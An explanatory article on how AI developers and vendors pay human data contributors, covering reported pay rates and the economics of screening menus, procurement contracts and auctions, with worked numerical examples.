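# Screening menus of task and payment contracts for paid human data contributors

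## Who is paid to produce human data, and what the developer cannot see

Human data is material that people make so that a company can train or test an AI model. It includes rankings of a chatbot's answers, ideal answers written by experts, grading checklists and attempts to make a model misbehave. A screening menu is a set of offers, each pairing an amount of work with a payment, which a buyer designs so that people with different private costs choose different offers. Economists developed the idea for procurement, where a government or firm buys from suppliers whose costs it cannot observe. AI developers are in a similar position because they buy work from many thousands of people, often through intermediaries, without knowing what an hour of work costs each person or how much care that person will take.

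### The kinds of work

Ranking is the best-known kind of human data work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The visible output may be a single click, but the labour is in the reading, which the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likens to the editorial work of judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people also read ChatGPT users' own prompts, including sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models.

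Writing is slower work, but developers now buy a lot of it. Dzieza (2026) explains why in *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check the result. A computer cannot check a financial analysis or an advertisement that way, so developers began paying professionals to write the tests. On one such project, people wrote a prompt, then the ideal answer, then a rubric, which is a detailed checklist of what makes an answer good. Sometimes the developer wants rubrics only for prompts that its model gets wrong, so the writer must first find such a prompt, called a "stumper". A single task can take several hours.

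Red-teamers look for more dangerous failures. They try to get a model to give harmful instructions, leak private information or abandon its rules, so that the developer can fix the fault before an outsider finds it. Safety evaluators work on the tests that help a developer decide whether a model is fit to release. They write test tasks, grade answers in fields such as biology or computer security, and sometimes attempt the tasks themselves to provide a human score for comparison. Their skills overlap with those used in ordinary test-writing, which has a large market. For example, a December 2026 listing, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests of models on mineral exploration data.

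People in the trade call all these workers contributors, whether they rank, write, attack or evaluate.

### From developer to vendor to contributor

Developers usually get human data through a vendor, a company that recruits the contributors, runs the project and delivers the data. Scale AI and Surge AI are established vendors. Mercor, founded in 2023, says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Dzieza, about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, under contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Contributors know the buyer only as "the client". Projects have codenames, and confidentiality agreements let contributors describe their work only in general terms, which makes it hard for them to prove their experience to their next employer.

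The work comes in bursts. For example, a developer finds its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and the project stops while the developer checks how the data affected the model. When the project resumes, the developer wants something slightly different. The new instructions make each task longer, so the vendor's original cost estimate is too low, and the vendor either cuts pay or presses people to work faster.

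Contributors bear much of this, because most of them are independent contractors with no guaranteed hours. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and attributed many of the complaints to people expecting a full-time job. Plaintiffs in three class actions against the company argue that it controls its workers too closely to treat them as contractors.

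### Hourly pay, per-task pay and the mixtures

Contributors are paid in a few basic ways. Under hourly pay, the vendor pays a set rate for the time logged, often using software that tracks activity on the contributor's computer. Under per-task pay, it pays a fixed price for each item, however long the item takes. Either can include a bonus for reaching a target for volume, hours or quality. Under a bounty, the developer pays for a specified result, such as a working attack on a model, and owes nothing if the contributor doesn't find one.

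Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for customers, recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It argues that people paid per task rush, skimming the instructions and doing the least that will pass. They also skip hard tasks in favour of short, easy ones, so the finished data set has too few hard cases, and Mercor says that separate rates for each level of difficulty are awkward to maintain. The guide adds that instructions are almost certain to change within a month, that each change alters how long a task takes, and that agreeing a new price can take weeks or require a pilot. A vendor paid a fixed price per item also gains by finding the cheapest labour, reviewing as little as possible and keeping quiet about both.

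Mercor concedes that hourly pay gives contributors no incentive to work quickly. Its answer is to hire experts, who it thinks are less likely to cheat for a little extra money, keep them interested in the work, and investigate anyone whose task times are far from typical. It also describes mixed schemes, in which a customer adds a per-task bonus to an hourly rate, caps the paid time for each task, or varies per-task prices with quality or complexity. All of these have drawbacks. A cap discourages people from taking complex tasks, and a price that depends on quality requires an objective rating of quality, which contributors will probably dispute.

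Mercor has a financial interest here because it takes a fixed percentage of what contributors earn. Its revenue grows with both the hours and the rate, and a slow hour brings in as much as a fast one. The guide partly acknowledges this interest when it warns that vendors may recommend over-qualified people. It gives no figures for its central commercial claim, that a 10% saving on each written example is trivial beside the cost of retraining a model after bad data. Still, its arguments about rushing and picking easy tasks are standard economics, and Mercor's interest doesn't make them less sound.

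Hourly pay looks less flexible than claimed, though. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described demands rising, time allowances shrinking and pay falling as a project went on, and many of them were on hourly rates at Mercor. One retail expert writing stumpers had her target time cut from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half. If she earned $50 an hour and could not safely bill beyond the target, the most she could earn from one task fell from $400 to $175. An hourly rate with a strict time target is close to a per-task price, so a customer who changes the instructions still ends up renegotiating that price, but with less notice to the contributor.

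### What the work pays in late 2026

Advertised rates run from under $20 an hour to $400. The fullest count comes from AITraining.jobs, a job board that has a commercial interest in making the work look attractive. It discloses in *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) that it may earn a commission when someone signs up through one of its links. On 5 December 2026, its page *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) put the median at $50 an hour and the typical range at $35 to $150, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. Its platform comparison, *The AI Training Rate Card*, covers roles open to US residents and gives $90 for red-teaming and safety work, with a median of $50 at Mercor and $150 at its rival AfterQuery. In law, medicine and finance, the platforms' medians range from $24 to $300.

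News reports support the upper part of that range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives an average of $110 for Mercor. Mercor's chief executive discusses paying poets $150 an hour in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. But most of these figures again come from advertisements, so they are weak evidence of what people earn. EconoTimes cautions that listings do not establish how common specialist work is or how steadily anyone can get it.

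Counting job listings also gives too much weight to small, well-paid projects. Mercor had roughly 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, and then invited them back to the same job at $16. A project of that size might appear on a job board as one advertisement and count the same as an advertisement for a single geophysicist.

Workers report far lower pay. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 US data workers, which the union's Alphabet branch ran with the advocacy group TechEquity. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and had 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they earned anything while no tasks were available. Someone at both medians who also waits eight hours unpaid makes $435 for 37 hours, which is less than $12 an hour.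 The union has an interest in such findings, and a survey of 160 people, some of them search-quality raters, is weak evidence of what a lawyer earns. Even so, unpaid waiting does reduce what contributors earn for their time to less than the hourly rate, and they have to allow for this when deciding whether to accept an offer.

### What the developer cannot see

A developer can observe credentials, logged hours and finished items. Four other things matter to it and are much harder to observe.

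One thing the developer cannot see is a contributor's cost of effort, meaning everything they give up or put up with to do the work. Katya, a former journalist in Dzieza's feature, had fun on her first project. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, found herself rushing through tasks at seven in the evening when her son needed her. The cost of effort for an hour of work differs between these two people, and their résumés would not show the difference.

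The developer also cannot easily see a contributor's skill. A degree in linguistics is easy to verify, but the ability to find questions that the newest model gets wrong is not, and the value of that ability can change even when the person does not. One linguist submitted three or four rubrics a week until the models improved, after which one a week was a good result. A manager looking only at the count could not have told whether the linguist had run out of hard questions or stopped trying.

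Effort is hard to observe even with tracking software. Chris, a former reality television writer, switched the tracker off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time, so his logged hours understated his work. The retail expert with the shrinking targets also switched the tracker off, but she did it to ask chatbots for help with her prompts, which the data companies strictly forbid. Her behavior is some evidence against Mercor's hope that expertise keeps people honest, though it is one case and she was under heavy pressure.

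Finally, the developer cannot fully see the quality of the result. Two rubrics for judging advertising copy can look equally thorough even though only one gives good copy higher scores, and the developer may not find out until it has trained a model on them. Vendors review some of the work and may slip in tasks with known answers, but these checks cover only a sample.

### Contracts, menus and the two information problems

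In economics, a contributor's type is what they privately know about themselves, chiefly their cost and sometimes their skill. The developer has to offer terms before it knows anyone's type. This problem is called adverse selection because the terms select who accepts them, often to the disadvantage of whoever set them. If a vendor cuts a rate from $21 to $16, the people who leave are those with better options, and they may well include the ones it most wanted to keep. Moral hazard arises after the contributor accepts, because the developer cannot see how much effort they make and they may make less than it is paying for.

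A contract is an offer that specifies the type of work, the amount, and how pay depends on what the developer can observe. It must satisfy a participation constraint, meaning the contributor must be at least as well off accepting it as declining it. A menu is a set of contracts from which each contributor picks one.

A hypothetical example shows why a menu might help. Two chemists are equally good at the work, but an hour of it costs one $20 and the other $40. The developer knows both kinds of chemist exist but cannot tell which is which. Asking them doesn't help, because both do best by answering $40. At a flat rate of $20 an hour, only the cheaper chemist has any reason to accept. At $40 both will accept, and the cheaper one receives $20 an hour above cost.

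Suppose the developer offers a choice of 30 hours a week for $900 or 10 hours for $400. The chemist whose cost is $20 an hour would gain $300 from the long contract and $200 from the short one, so chooses the long one. The chemist whose cost is $40 an hour would lose $300 on the long contract and break even on the short one, so the short one just meets the participation constraint. Their choices reveal their costs, and the developer gets 40 hours for $1,300 instead of the $1,600 it would pay at a flat $40 an hour.

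But the developer has paid for this knowledge. The cheaper chemist still receives $300 more than the work cost, and the other works 10 hours when the developer might have wanted 30. The example also leaves out skill, effort and quality, which are hard to observe in human data. Once these are included, can a choice of terms still make contributors reveal what the work costs them, and is that knowledge worth what the developer has to pay for it?

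## How a menu of workloads and payments separates low-cost from high-cost contributors

In the simplest case, cost is the only thing a contributor knows that the developer doesn't. The developer can count finished tasks and verify their quality, so its only problem is adverse selection.

Suppose that q tasks from one contributor in a week are worth 60q − q²/2 dollars to the developer. The first task is worth $59.50 and each later one is worth $1 less than the one before, as might happen if a contributor's later examples increasingly repeat earlier ones. Half of the contributors have a cost of $10 per task and the other half $20. All of them do equally good work.

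A developer that knew each contributor's cost would keep buying tasks from them until the next one was worth no more than it cost. After q tasks, one more is worth $(60 − q), so a low-cost contributor would do 50 tasks and a high-cost contributor 40. The developer would pay them $500 and $800 respectively, just enough to cover their costs. It would make $1,250 on the low-cost contributor and $800 on the high-cost one, or $1,025 on average.

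Those contracts stop working once contributors can choose between them. A low-cost contributor would earn nothing above cost by doing 50 tasks for $500, but $400 above cost by doing 40 tasks for $800, so everyone would choose the 40 tasks.

### Why the developer needs only a menu

The revelation principle is the theorem that a well-chosen menu of contracts does at least as well as any more elaborate scheme, such as interviewing people, haggling, or setting terms from a long questionnaire. The developer can reach any outcome of such a scheme by asking contributors for their type and attaching a contract to each answer, with the contracts chosen so that everyone does best by answering truthfully.

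The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof that can be illustrated with the questionnaire. Suppose low-cost contributors choose the answers that suit them and get 45 tasks for $840, while high-cost contributors choose different answers and get 35 tasks for $720. The developer can drop the questionnaire and offer those two contracts directly. Low-cost contributors could already have got the 35 tasks by copying the other group's answers. They didn't, so they won't choose that contract now, and high-cost contributors won't choose the 45 tasks for the same reason. Myerson (2007) explains in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that anyone who could gain by lying in the new scheme could already have gained by "lying to himself" in the old one.

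Myerson lists five papers, including one of his own, that reached the principle independently between 1977 and 1981. Leonid Hurwicz had introduced the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972. A menu is incentive compatible if each type does best by picking the contract meant for it.

So with two types, the developer only has to find the best two contracts. The principle assumes that people choose what is best for them and that the developer keeps to the terms it announced.

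### Finding the best two contracts

Let the contract for low-cost contributors be q₁ tasks for t₁ dollars, and the contract for high-cost contributors q₂ tasks for t₂ dollars. The menu has to satisfy four conditions:

- Participation for low-cost contributors: t₁ − 10q₁ ≥ 0.
- Participation for high-cost contributors: t₂ − 20q₂ ≥ 0.
- Incentive compatibility for low-cost contributors: t₁ − 10q₁ ≥ t₂ − 10q₂.
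- Incentive compatibility for high-cost contributors: t₂ − 20q₂ ≥ t₁ − 20q₁.

Rearranging the two incentive conditions gives

10(q₁ − q₂) ≤ t₁ − t₂ ≤ 20(q₁ − q₂).

The workload meant for low-cost contributors therefore has to be at least as large as the one meant for high-cost contributors. If it is larger, the developer must pay between $10 and $20 for each extra task, which is enough to attract a low-cost contributor but too little to attract a high-cost one. The menu can separate the two types because an extra task always costs the high-cost type more, a property economists call single crossing. If contributors differed only in a fixed cost, such as the bother of installing the vendor's software, they would all want the same payment for an extra task, and no choice of workloads could separate them.

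The developer wants to pay as little as possible, so it pays high-cost contributors exactly their cost, t₂ = 20q₂. But a low-cost contributor who took that contract would gain $10 on each of its q₂ tasks. To keep low-cost contributors on their own contract, the developer has to give them the same gain there, so t₁ = 10q₁ + 10q₂. The 10q₂ is the information rent, the amount a low-cost contributor earns above cost because the developer cannot tell who is low-cost, and it depends only on the workload in the high-cost contract.

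Putting these payments into the developer's average profit gives

½(60q₁ − q₁²/2 − 10q₁ − 10q₂) + ½(60q₂ − q₂²/2 − 20q₂).

An extra task for a low-cost contributor costs the developer only $10, so the developer sets 60 − q₁ = 10, which gives 50 tasks. An extra task for a high-cost contributor costs $20 and also raises the rent of a low-cost contributor by $10. Because the two groups are the same size, the total cost to the developer is $30, so the developer sets 60 − q₂ = 30, which gives 30 tasks.

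The best menu is therefore 50 tasks for $800 or 30 tasks for $600. A low-cost contributor gains $300 from either contract ($800 − $500 or $600 − $300), and the developer can break the tie by adding a dollar to the $800. A high-cost contributor breaks even on the smaller contract and would lose $200 on the larger, so all four conditions hold.

| Offer | Low-cost contributor | High-cost contributor | Average profit |
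|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knows each cost | 50 tasks for $500 | 40 tasks for $800 | $1,025 |
| Best menu | 50 tasks for $800 | 30 tasks for $600 | $850 |
| Menu with uncut workloads | 50 tasks for $900 | 40 tasks for $800 | $825 |
| Best single offer | 40 tasks for $800 | 40 tasks for $800 | $800 |
| Single offer that only low-cost contributors accept | 50 tasks for $500 | none | $625 |

Not knowing contributors' costs leaves the developer $175 worse off per contributor on average, even with the best menu. The developer pays a $300 rent to each low-cost contributor, and since they are half of the pool, this averages $150. The other $25 is value that nobody receives. The high-cost workload leaves out ten tasks that would have been worth $250 and cost only $200 to produce, which loses $50 on each high-cost contributor, or $25 on average.

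The developer accepts that waste because adding the ten tasks back would make the smaller contract more tempting to low-cost contributors and raise the rent from $300 to $400. High-cost contributors get less work than they would if the developer knew their costs, even though nothing is wrong with their work and they would do more at $20 a task.

### When the developer misjudges its contributors

The larger the share of contributors with low costs, the more the developer should cut the high-cost workload. If that share is p, the same calculation gives q₂ = 40 − 10p/(1 − p). When three quarters of contributors have low costs, the smaller contract is 10 tasks. At four fifths it falls to zero, and the developer does best to offer only 50 tasks for $500 and hire no high-cost contributors.

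A wrong guess about p doesn't stop the menu from separating people, because p appears in none of the four conditions. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) makes the same point about auctions: bidders still take part and bid honestly when the seller has misjudged how likely each valuation is. But the seller earns less, and so would the developer. The menu above earns $950 from each low-cost contributor and $750 from each high-cost one. If only a fifth of contributors have low costs, the average is $790, less than the $800 from the single offer. A menu fitted to the true share would earn about $812. So a developer that thinks half of its contributors are low-cost, when the real share is below a quarter, would earn more from the single offer than from this menu.

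Mistakes about the costs themselves can do more damage. If the high-cost contributors' cost is actually $22 per task, they would lose $60 by doing 30 tasks for $600, so they would all decline and the developer would lose half of its workforce. The developer may not have considered that costs could be that high. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a buyer who is unaware of some high-cost types, and a supplier who can disclose that such types exist before the buyer chooses its menu.

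### Costs spread evenly between $10 and $20

Real contributors have many different costs, not just two. Suppose costs are spread evenly between $10 and $20. Let F(c) be the share of contributors whose cost is c or less, and let f(c) be the density, the share per dollar of cost. Here F(c) = (c − 10)/10 and f(c) = 1/10. The developer now chooses a workload q(c) for each cost c.

The rent comes first. A contributor who takes the contract meant for someone whose cost is a cent higher gains a cent on each task in it. To prevent this, the developer must let the rent rise, as cost falls, at a rate equal to the workload. The contributor with a cost of $20 gets no rent. Everyone else's is the running total of the workloads above them:

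rent at cost c = ∫ q(s) ds, from s = c to s = 20.

Giving one contributor an extra task therefore raises the rent of every contributor with lower costs. For example, contributors with costs between $15.00 and $15.10 make up 1% of the total, and half of all contributors have lower costs. If the developer gives everyone in that 1% one more task, it pays them $15 each and must also pay every lower-cost contributor 10 cents more. Paying 10 cents to half of the contributors costs as much as paying $5 to 1% of them, so each extra task costs the developer $20 in total.

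The general formula for this is the virtual cost, c + F(c)/f(c), which is a contributor's own cost plus the extra rent the developer must pay lower-cost contributors in order to hire that person. The fraction is large when many contributors have lower costs (high F(c)) and few have costs near c (low f(c)), because the developer then pays a lot of extra rent for few extra tasks. If costs are spread evenly from $10 to $20, F(c)/f(c) is c − 10, so the virtual cost is 2c − 10. This equals the actual cost of $10 for the lowest-cost contributor, but is $30 for the highest-cost contributor, whose actual cost is $20.

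The developer buys tasks until the next one is worth its virtual cost. Setting 60 − q = 2c − 10 gives

q(c) = 70 − 2c.

Adding up these workloads between c and 20 gives a rent of 1,000 − 70c + c². The payment is the contributor's cost, c(70 − 2c), plus the rent, which simplifies to

t(c) = 1,000 − c².

| Cost per task | Tasks if developer knew the cost | Tasks under the menu | Payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
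| $10.00 | 50 | 50 | $900.00 | $400.00 |
| $12.50 | 47.5 | 45 | $843.75 | $281.25 |
| $15.00 | 45 | 40 | $775.00 | $175.00 |
| $17.50 | 42.5 | 35 | $693.75 | $81.25 |
| $20.00 | 40 | 30 | $600.00 | $0.00 |

As in the two-cost case, the cheapest contributor does as much as if the developer knew everything, and the cut deepens as cost rises.

The financial gain is smaller, though, at about $17 per contributor, or 2%, against $50 in the two-cost example. The full menu earns the developer about $817 per contributor. The best single offer is again 40 tasks for $800, which everyone accepts, and it earns $800. If the developer knew each contributor's cost, it would earn $1,017, so the menu recovers only about $17 of the $217 lost by not knowing. A menu that took contributors an hour to understand, or that a vendor had to pay staff to explain, could easily cost more than the $17 it adds.

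### Why the rate per task should fall

The developer can publish the payment as a function of the workload, 1,000 − (70 − q)²/4 for anything from 30 to 50 tasks, without showing c anywhere in the offer. The rate for one more task is then (70 − q)/2, which falls from $20 at 30 tasks to $15 at 40 and $10 at 50. People keep working until the next task pays only what it costs them. A contributor with a cost of $15 therefore stops at 40, and the developer can infer the cost from where they stop.

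The menu gives the developer, as the buyer, a quantity discount. Contributors with the largest workloads earn the most in total but the least per task, at $18 each for 50 tasks compared with $20 each for 30. The Academy's 2007 survey traces this result to research on sellers. Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen in 1978, and Eric Maskin and John Riley in 1984, studied a monopolist that doesn't know its customers' tastes. Such a seller does better with quantity discounts than with one fixed price per unit.

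Volume bonuses, which raise a contributor's pay sharply at a target, tend to draw both kinds of contributor to the same workload. Suppose a developer facing the original two kinds pays $20 a task for up to 50 tasks, plus $100 to anyone who completes all 50. High-cost contributors break even at any smaller workload and gain $100 at 50, so they do 50, as do low-cost contributors. The developer pays everyone $1,100, cannot tell the two kinds apart, and makes $650 per contributor, compared with $850 from the best menu. When each task costs a contributor the same amount, any scheme whose rate rises with volume tends to push contributors towards the maximum, because anyone who finds the next task worth doing will gain even more from the one after it.

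A volume bonus can still make sense for reasons unrelated to identifying low-cost contributors. In the example, a contributor's hundredth task costs them as much as the first, but in real projects people have to learn long instructions, and they get quicker with practice. A developer that has paid to train someone may sensibly pay extra to keep them until the batch is finished.

### Ironing, and leaving out the costliest contributors

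The workload formula is usable only if virtual cost rises with actual cost. Suppose that half of the contributors have a cost of $10 per task, a tenth $15 and two fifths $20. There are five cheaper contributors for every $15 contributor, and each task given to a $15 contributor raises the rent of each of those five by $5, so its virtual cost is 15 + 5 × 5 = $40. The same calculation for a $20 contributor gives 20 + 1.5 × 5 = $27.50. The formula would then assign 20 tasks to each $15 contributor and 32.5 to each $20 contributor. No payments can sustain these workloads, because the $20 contributors would need at least $250 more to do the extra 12.5 tasks, and the $15 contributors would also accept that offer, since those tasks cost them only $187.50.

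The developer has to give both groups the same contract. Averaging their virtual costs, weighted by group size, gives $30 and a workload of 30 tasks. The best menu is therefore the one from the two-cost example, 50 tasks for $800 or 30 for $600, and the $15 contributors choose the 30. Economists call this ironing, because it flattens the stretch where workloads would have risen with cost. Myerson worked out the general method in his 1981 paper on auctions. Applied to procurement, the method plots the running total of virtual cost as contributors are added from lowest to highest cost. It then replaces any stretch where the slope falls with a straight line beneath it, and everyone along that line gets the same contract.

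So contributors with quite different circumstances may choose the same contract even when the developer has designed the menu perfectly. A vendor that sees this can't conclude that its menu is bad.

The developer may also do best to leave some contributors out. When costs are spread evenly from $10 to $20, the highest virtual cost is $30 and the first task is worth about $60, so everyone gets work. If the range extends to $50, virtual cost is still 2c − 10, but it reaches $60 at a cost of $35. Contributors with costs from $35 to $50, three eighths of the total, get no contract they would accept. The first task from any of them would be worth more than it costs, but buying it would raise the total rent paid to lower-cost contributors by more than the developer gained.

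A seller can also do best by excluding some buyers. In Myerson's example, a seller has no use for an object, and the only buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The seller earns the highest average revenue, $25, by refusing to sell for less than $50. Half of the time there is no sale, even though both sides could have gained from one. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find that excluding high-cost firms can be optimal even for a regulator that can only control the firm's price and cannot pay or charge it.

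### From selling to buying

Baron and Myerson (1982) brought the theory to procurement in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*. In their model, a regulator asks a firm to report its costs and sets the firm's price and subsidy based on the report. The participation condition again requires that the firm not make a loss, and the incentive condition requires that it have no reason to lie.

Unlike a profit-seeking developer, their regulator doesn't treat a dollar of rent as entirely a loss, because it maximises a weighted sum of what consumers gain and what the firm earns. A developer that cared about its contributors' earnings would behave similarly. If it counted each dollar of rent as a 50-cent loss, an extra task for a high-cost contributor in the two-cost example would effectively cost it $25, and it would set the workload at 35 tasks instead of 30. If it counted rent as no loss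 at all, it would not cut the workload, because the purpose of the cut is to keep rents down.

Baron and Myerson took the firm's cost as given. But firms can often lower their costs by working harder, and a buyer may see what a firm spent without knowing how hard it tried to save. Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986) solved this version of the problem. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the firm announces the cost it expects, and the buyer then pays a lump sum plus a share of any overrun that depends on the announcement. A firm that announces the lowest possible cost gets a fixed price and bears any overrun in full, so it makes the ideal amount of effort. Firms that announce higher costs are reimbursed for part of the overrun, and they try less hard.

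The buyer accepts the lost effort for the same reason that the developer cuts the high-cost workload. A fixed price high enough to cover the highest-cost firm's costs would give every other firm an enormous profit. Reimbursing all costs would remove these rents, but it would also remove any reason to cut costs. The best menu lies between the two, and every firm except the highest-cost one earns some rent. The Academy concludes that needlessly high costs don't by themselves prove that a contract is badly designed.

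In human data work, hourly pay is roughly a cost-reimbursement contract, and per-task pay is roughly a fixed-price contract. If this comparison holds, a developer should let contributors choose between the two and expect the quick ones to choose per-task pay.

### How much two contracts can do

A developer is unlikely to offer contributors a formula such as 1,000 − (70 − q)²/4, but it loses little by offering a few fixed contracts instead. If costs per task are spread evenly from $10 to $20, the best pair of contracts is 45 tasks for $850 and 35 tasks for $700. Contributors with costs below $15 take the first, and the rest take the second. The developer earns about $812 per contributor from this pair, compared with $800 from a single contract and about $817 from the full menu. Two contracts therefore capture exactly three quarters of the full menu's gain over a single contract, and a third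 would raise that share to eight ninths.

*Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) shows that, in the Laffont and Tirole setting, a menu with just a fixed price and full cost reimbursement secures at least the same three quarters of the gain from the best possible menu. The result depends on costs being evenly spread and on a particular formula for how unpleasant it is to cut them.

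Offering suppliers a choice between a fixed price and full cost reimbursement can capture three quarters of the saving from the best possible menu, but that saving can be small. Suppose suppliers' costs before any special effort are spread evenly from $100 to $200, and each supplier can cut its cost by $40 through hard work that is a personal burden worth $20. The best fixed price to offer alongside reimbursement is then $100. Suppliers who start between $100 and $120 take the fixed price, because hard work brings their total burden down to between $80 and $100. The others take reimbursement and make no special effort. The buyer pays $100 to a fifth of its suppliers instead of the $110 they would have cost on average, which saves $2 per supplier averaged over the whole group. The best possible menu would save $2.67, less than 2% of the average supplier's $150 cost.

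Chu and Sappington's *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* tested the case where costs are not evenly spread, measuring gains over full reimbursement alone. When most suppliers are low-cost, Rogerson's pair of contracts secures more than three quarters of the possible gain. When most are high-cost and the range of costs is wide, it does badly. In one case, the range is ten times the largest saving that effort can produce, and only one supplier in sixteen falls in the cheaper half of it. The pair then secures under 19% of the possible gain, and in a more extreme case less than 1%. Suppliers make full effort if they accept the fixed price and none if they decline it. To attract many high-cost suppliers, the buyer has to set a price that overpays the low-cost ones.

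Chu and Sappington replace the fixed price with a lump sum plus a set share of the costs, and keep full reimbursement as the other option. More suppliers accept the new option than accepted the fixed price, and each of them makes a moderate effort. Chu and Sappington proved that the new pair secures more than 2/e (about 73%) of the possible gain for every cost distribution in the family they studied. It secures 80% in the case where Rogerson's pair secured 19%, and almost 90% when costs are evenly spread over a wide range. In their simulations with hump-shaped distributions, where middling costs are the most common, the share also stayed above 73%. For a vendor, the equivalent would be a choice between an ordinary hourly rate and a lower hourly rate with a payment for each finished task.

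Offering two contracts can also make sense for a buyer that knows very little. The economist Daniel Garrett considers a buyer that wants to limit the most it might have to pay on average, whatever the supplier's preferences turn out to be. A menu of a fixed price and cost reimbursement achieves this. Some more complicated schemes do equally well by that standard, but any that cost less in some cases cost more in others.

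Some evidence also comes from outside the models. The Academy's 2014 survey reports that some US regulators have offered firms a choice between a capped price and cost reimbursement. It also cites a 2002 estimate by Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi that French cities could raise welfare significantly by offering their bus and tram operators a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement. That estimate comes from a statistical model of the operators, not a trial.

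A regulator can check a firm's accounts before reimbursing it, but a developer that offers hourly pay as one of the two options has to rely on logged hours. Some of Dzieza's interviewees switched the tracker off while they worked, so their records would make a slow contributor look quick. A developer that used those records to set its per-task price would set it too low.

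## Buying from many contributors with a fixed budget

A menu is designed for one contributor at a time, on the assumption that the developer can hire as many as it likes. Often, though, a vendor has one job and several people who could do it, or a fixed budget and more applicants than it will cover. Contributors then compete with each other, which holds prices down even without a menu, but the developer also has to keep its payments within the budget.

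### An auction for one job

Suppose a rubric is worth $24 to the developer and several contributors could write it equally well. Their costs are spread evenly from $10 to $20, so a contributor with cost c again has a virtual cost of 2c − 10. Myerson designed his 1981 auction for a seller with one object, and *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) adapts his method to buying.

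The developer asks everyone for a bid, calculates each person's virtual cost as if their bid were their true cost, and hires the person with the lowest virtual cost. It hires nobody if every virtual cost is above $24, which happens when every bid is above $17, because 2 × 17 − 10 = 24. It pays the winner the highest amount they could have bid and still won.

With bids of $12, $15 and $19, the first contributor wins and receives $15. With bids of $12, $18 and $19, the first wins and receives the $17 ceiling. With bids of $18 and $19, nobody gets the job, even though work costing $18 would have produced something worth $24. Contributors do best to bid their true cost, because a bid affects whether they win but not what they receive if they do. Someone with a cost of $12 who bid $16 against a rival's $15 would lose the job and miss out on a $3 profit.

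Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026) describe the selling version as a second-price auction with a reserve price, provided the seller has the same expectations of every bidder. If a buyer expects different costs from different bidders, the lowest bidder may lose. Suppose the developer knows that experienced contributors have costs from $10 to $20 and beginners from $14 to $20. A beginner's virtual cost is 2c − 14, so a beginner who bids $15 (virtual cost $16) beats an experienced contributor who bids $14 (virtual cost $18). The beginner receives $16. The developer gains on average from this handicap because it reduces the rent of experienced contributors with low costs, but it would be hard to explain to the contributor who lost with the lower bid.

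With only one contributor, the auction becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $17. At a price p between $10 and $20, the contributor accepts with probability (p − 10)/10, so the developer's average profit is (24 − p)(p − 10)/10. This is highest at $17, where it equals $4.90. If the developer offered $20, the contributor would always accept, and the profit would be $4.

The ceiling stays at $17 however many people bid, but its effect on the developer's earnings soon becomes negligible as more people bid. With two bidders, the developer earns $7.51 on average with the ceiling and $7.33 if it will pay up to $20. With five, it earns $10.67 either way, to the nearest cent. A vendor with one suitable contributor would gain more by finding a second than by calculating the best price for the first.

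### How synthetic data lowers the ceiling

A developer that can generate the data with a model has less reason to pay a person for it. Suppose a synthetic rubric would leave the developer $8 better off, after the cost of producing it. Hiring a person instead adds only $16, so the ceiling falls to $13. Each extra dollar of benefit from the substitute lowers the ceiling by 50 cents. Once the benefit reaches $14, the ceiling is $10 and practically nobody will accept.

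Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, measured how well synthetic data substitutes for human data when one budget has to cover both. They trained three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which a person or another model had marked the better one. The two tasks were giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts. The researchers then recorded how often a separate model judged each trained model's answers better than reference answers.

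The estimated cost of a human-labelled pair was $1.30, compared with about 1 cent for a synthetic helpfulness pair and 2 cents for a synthetic summary pair. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or got slightly worse.

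Human data required far more spending than synthetic data. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Mixing the two sources didn't help either. On summaries, one model won 72% of comparisons after its best synthetic training, 59% after training on $13,000 of human data, and 52% to 56% when the researchers split the $13,000 between the two sources.

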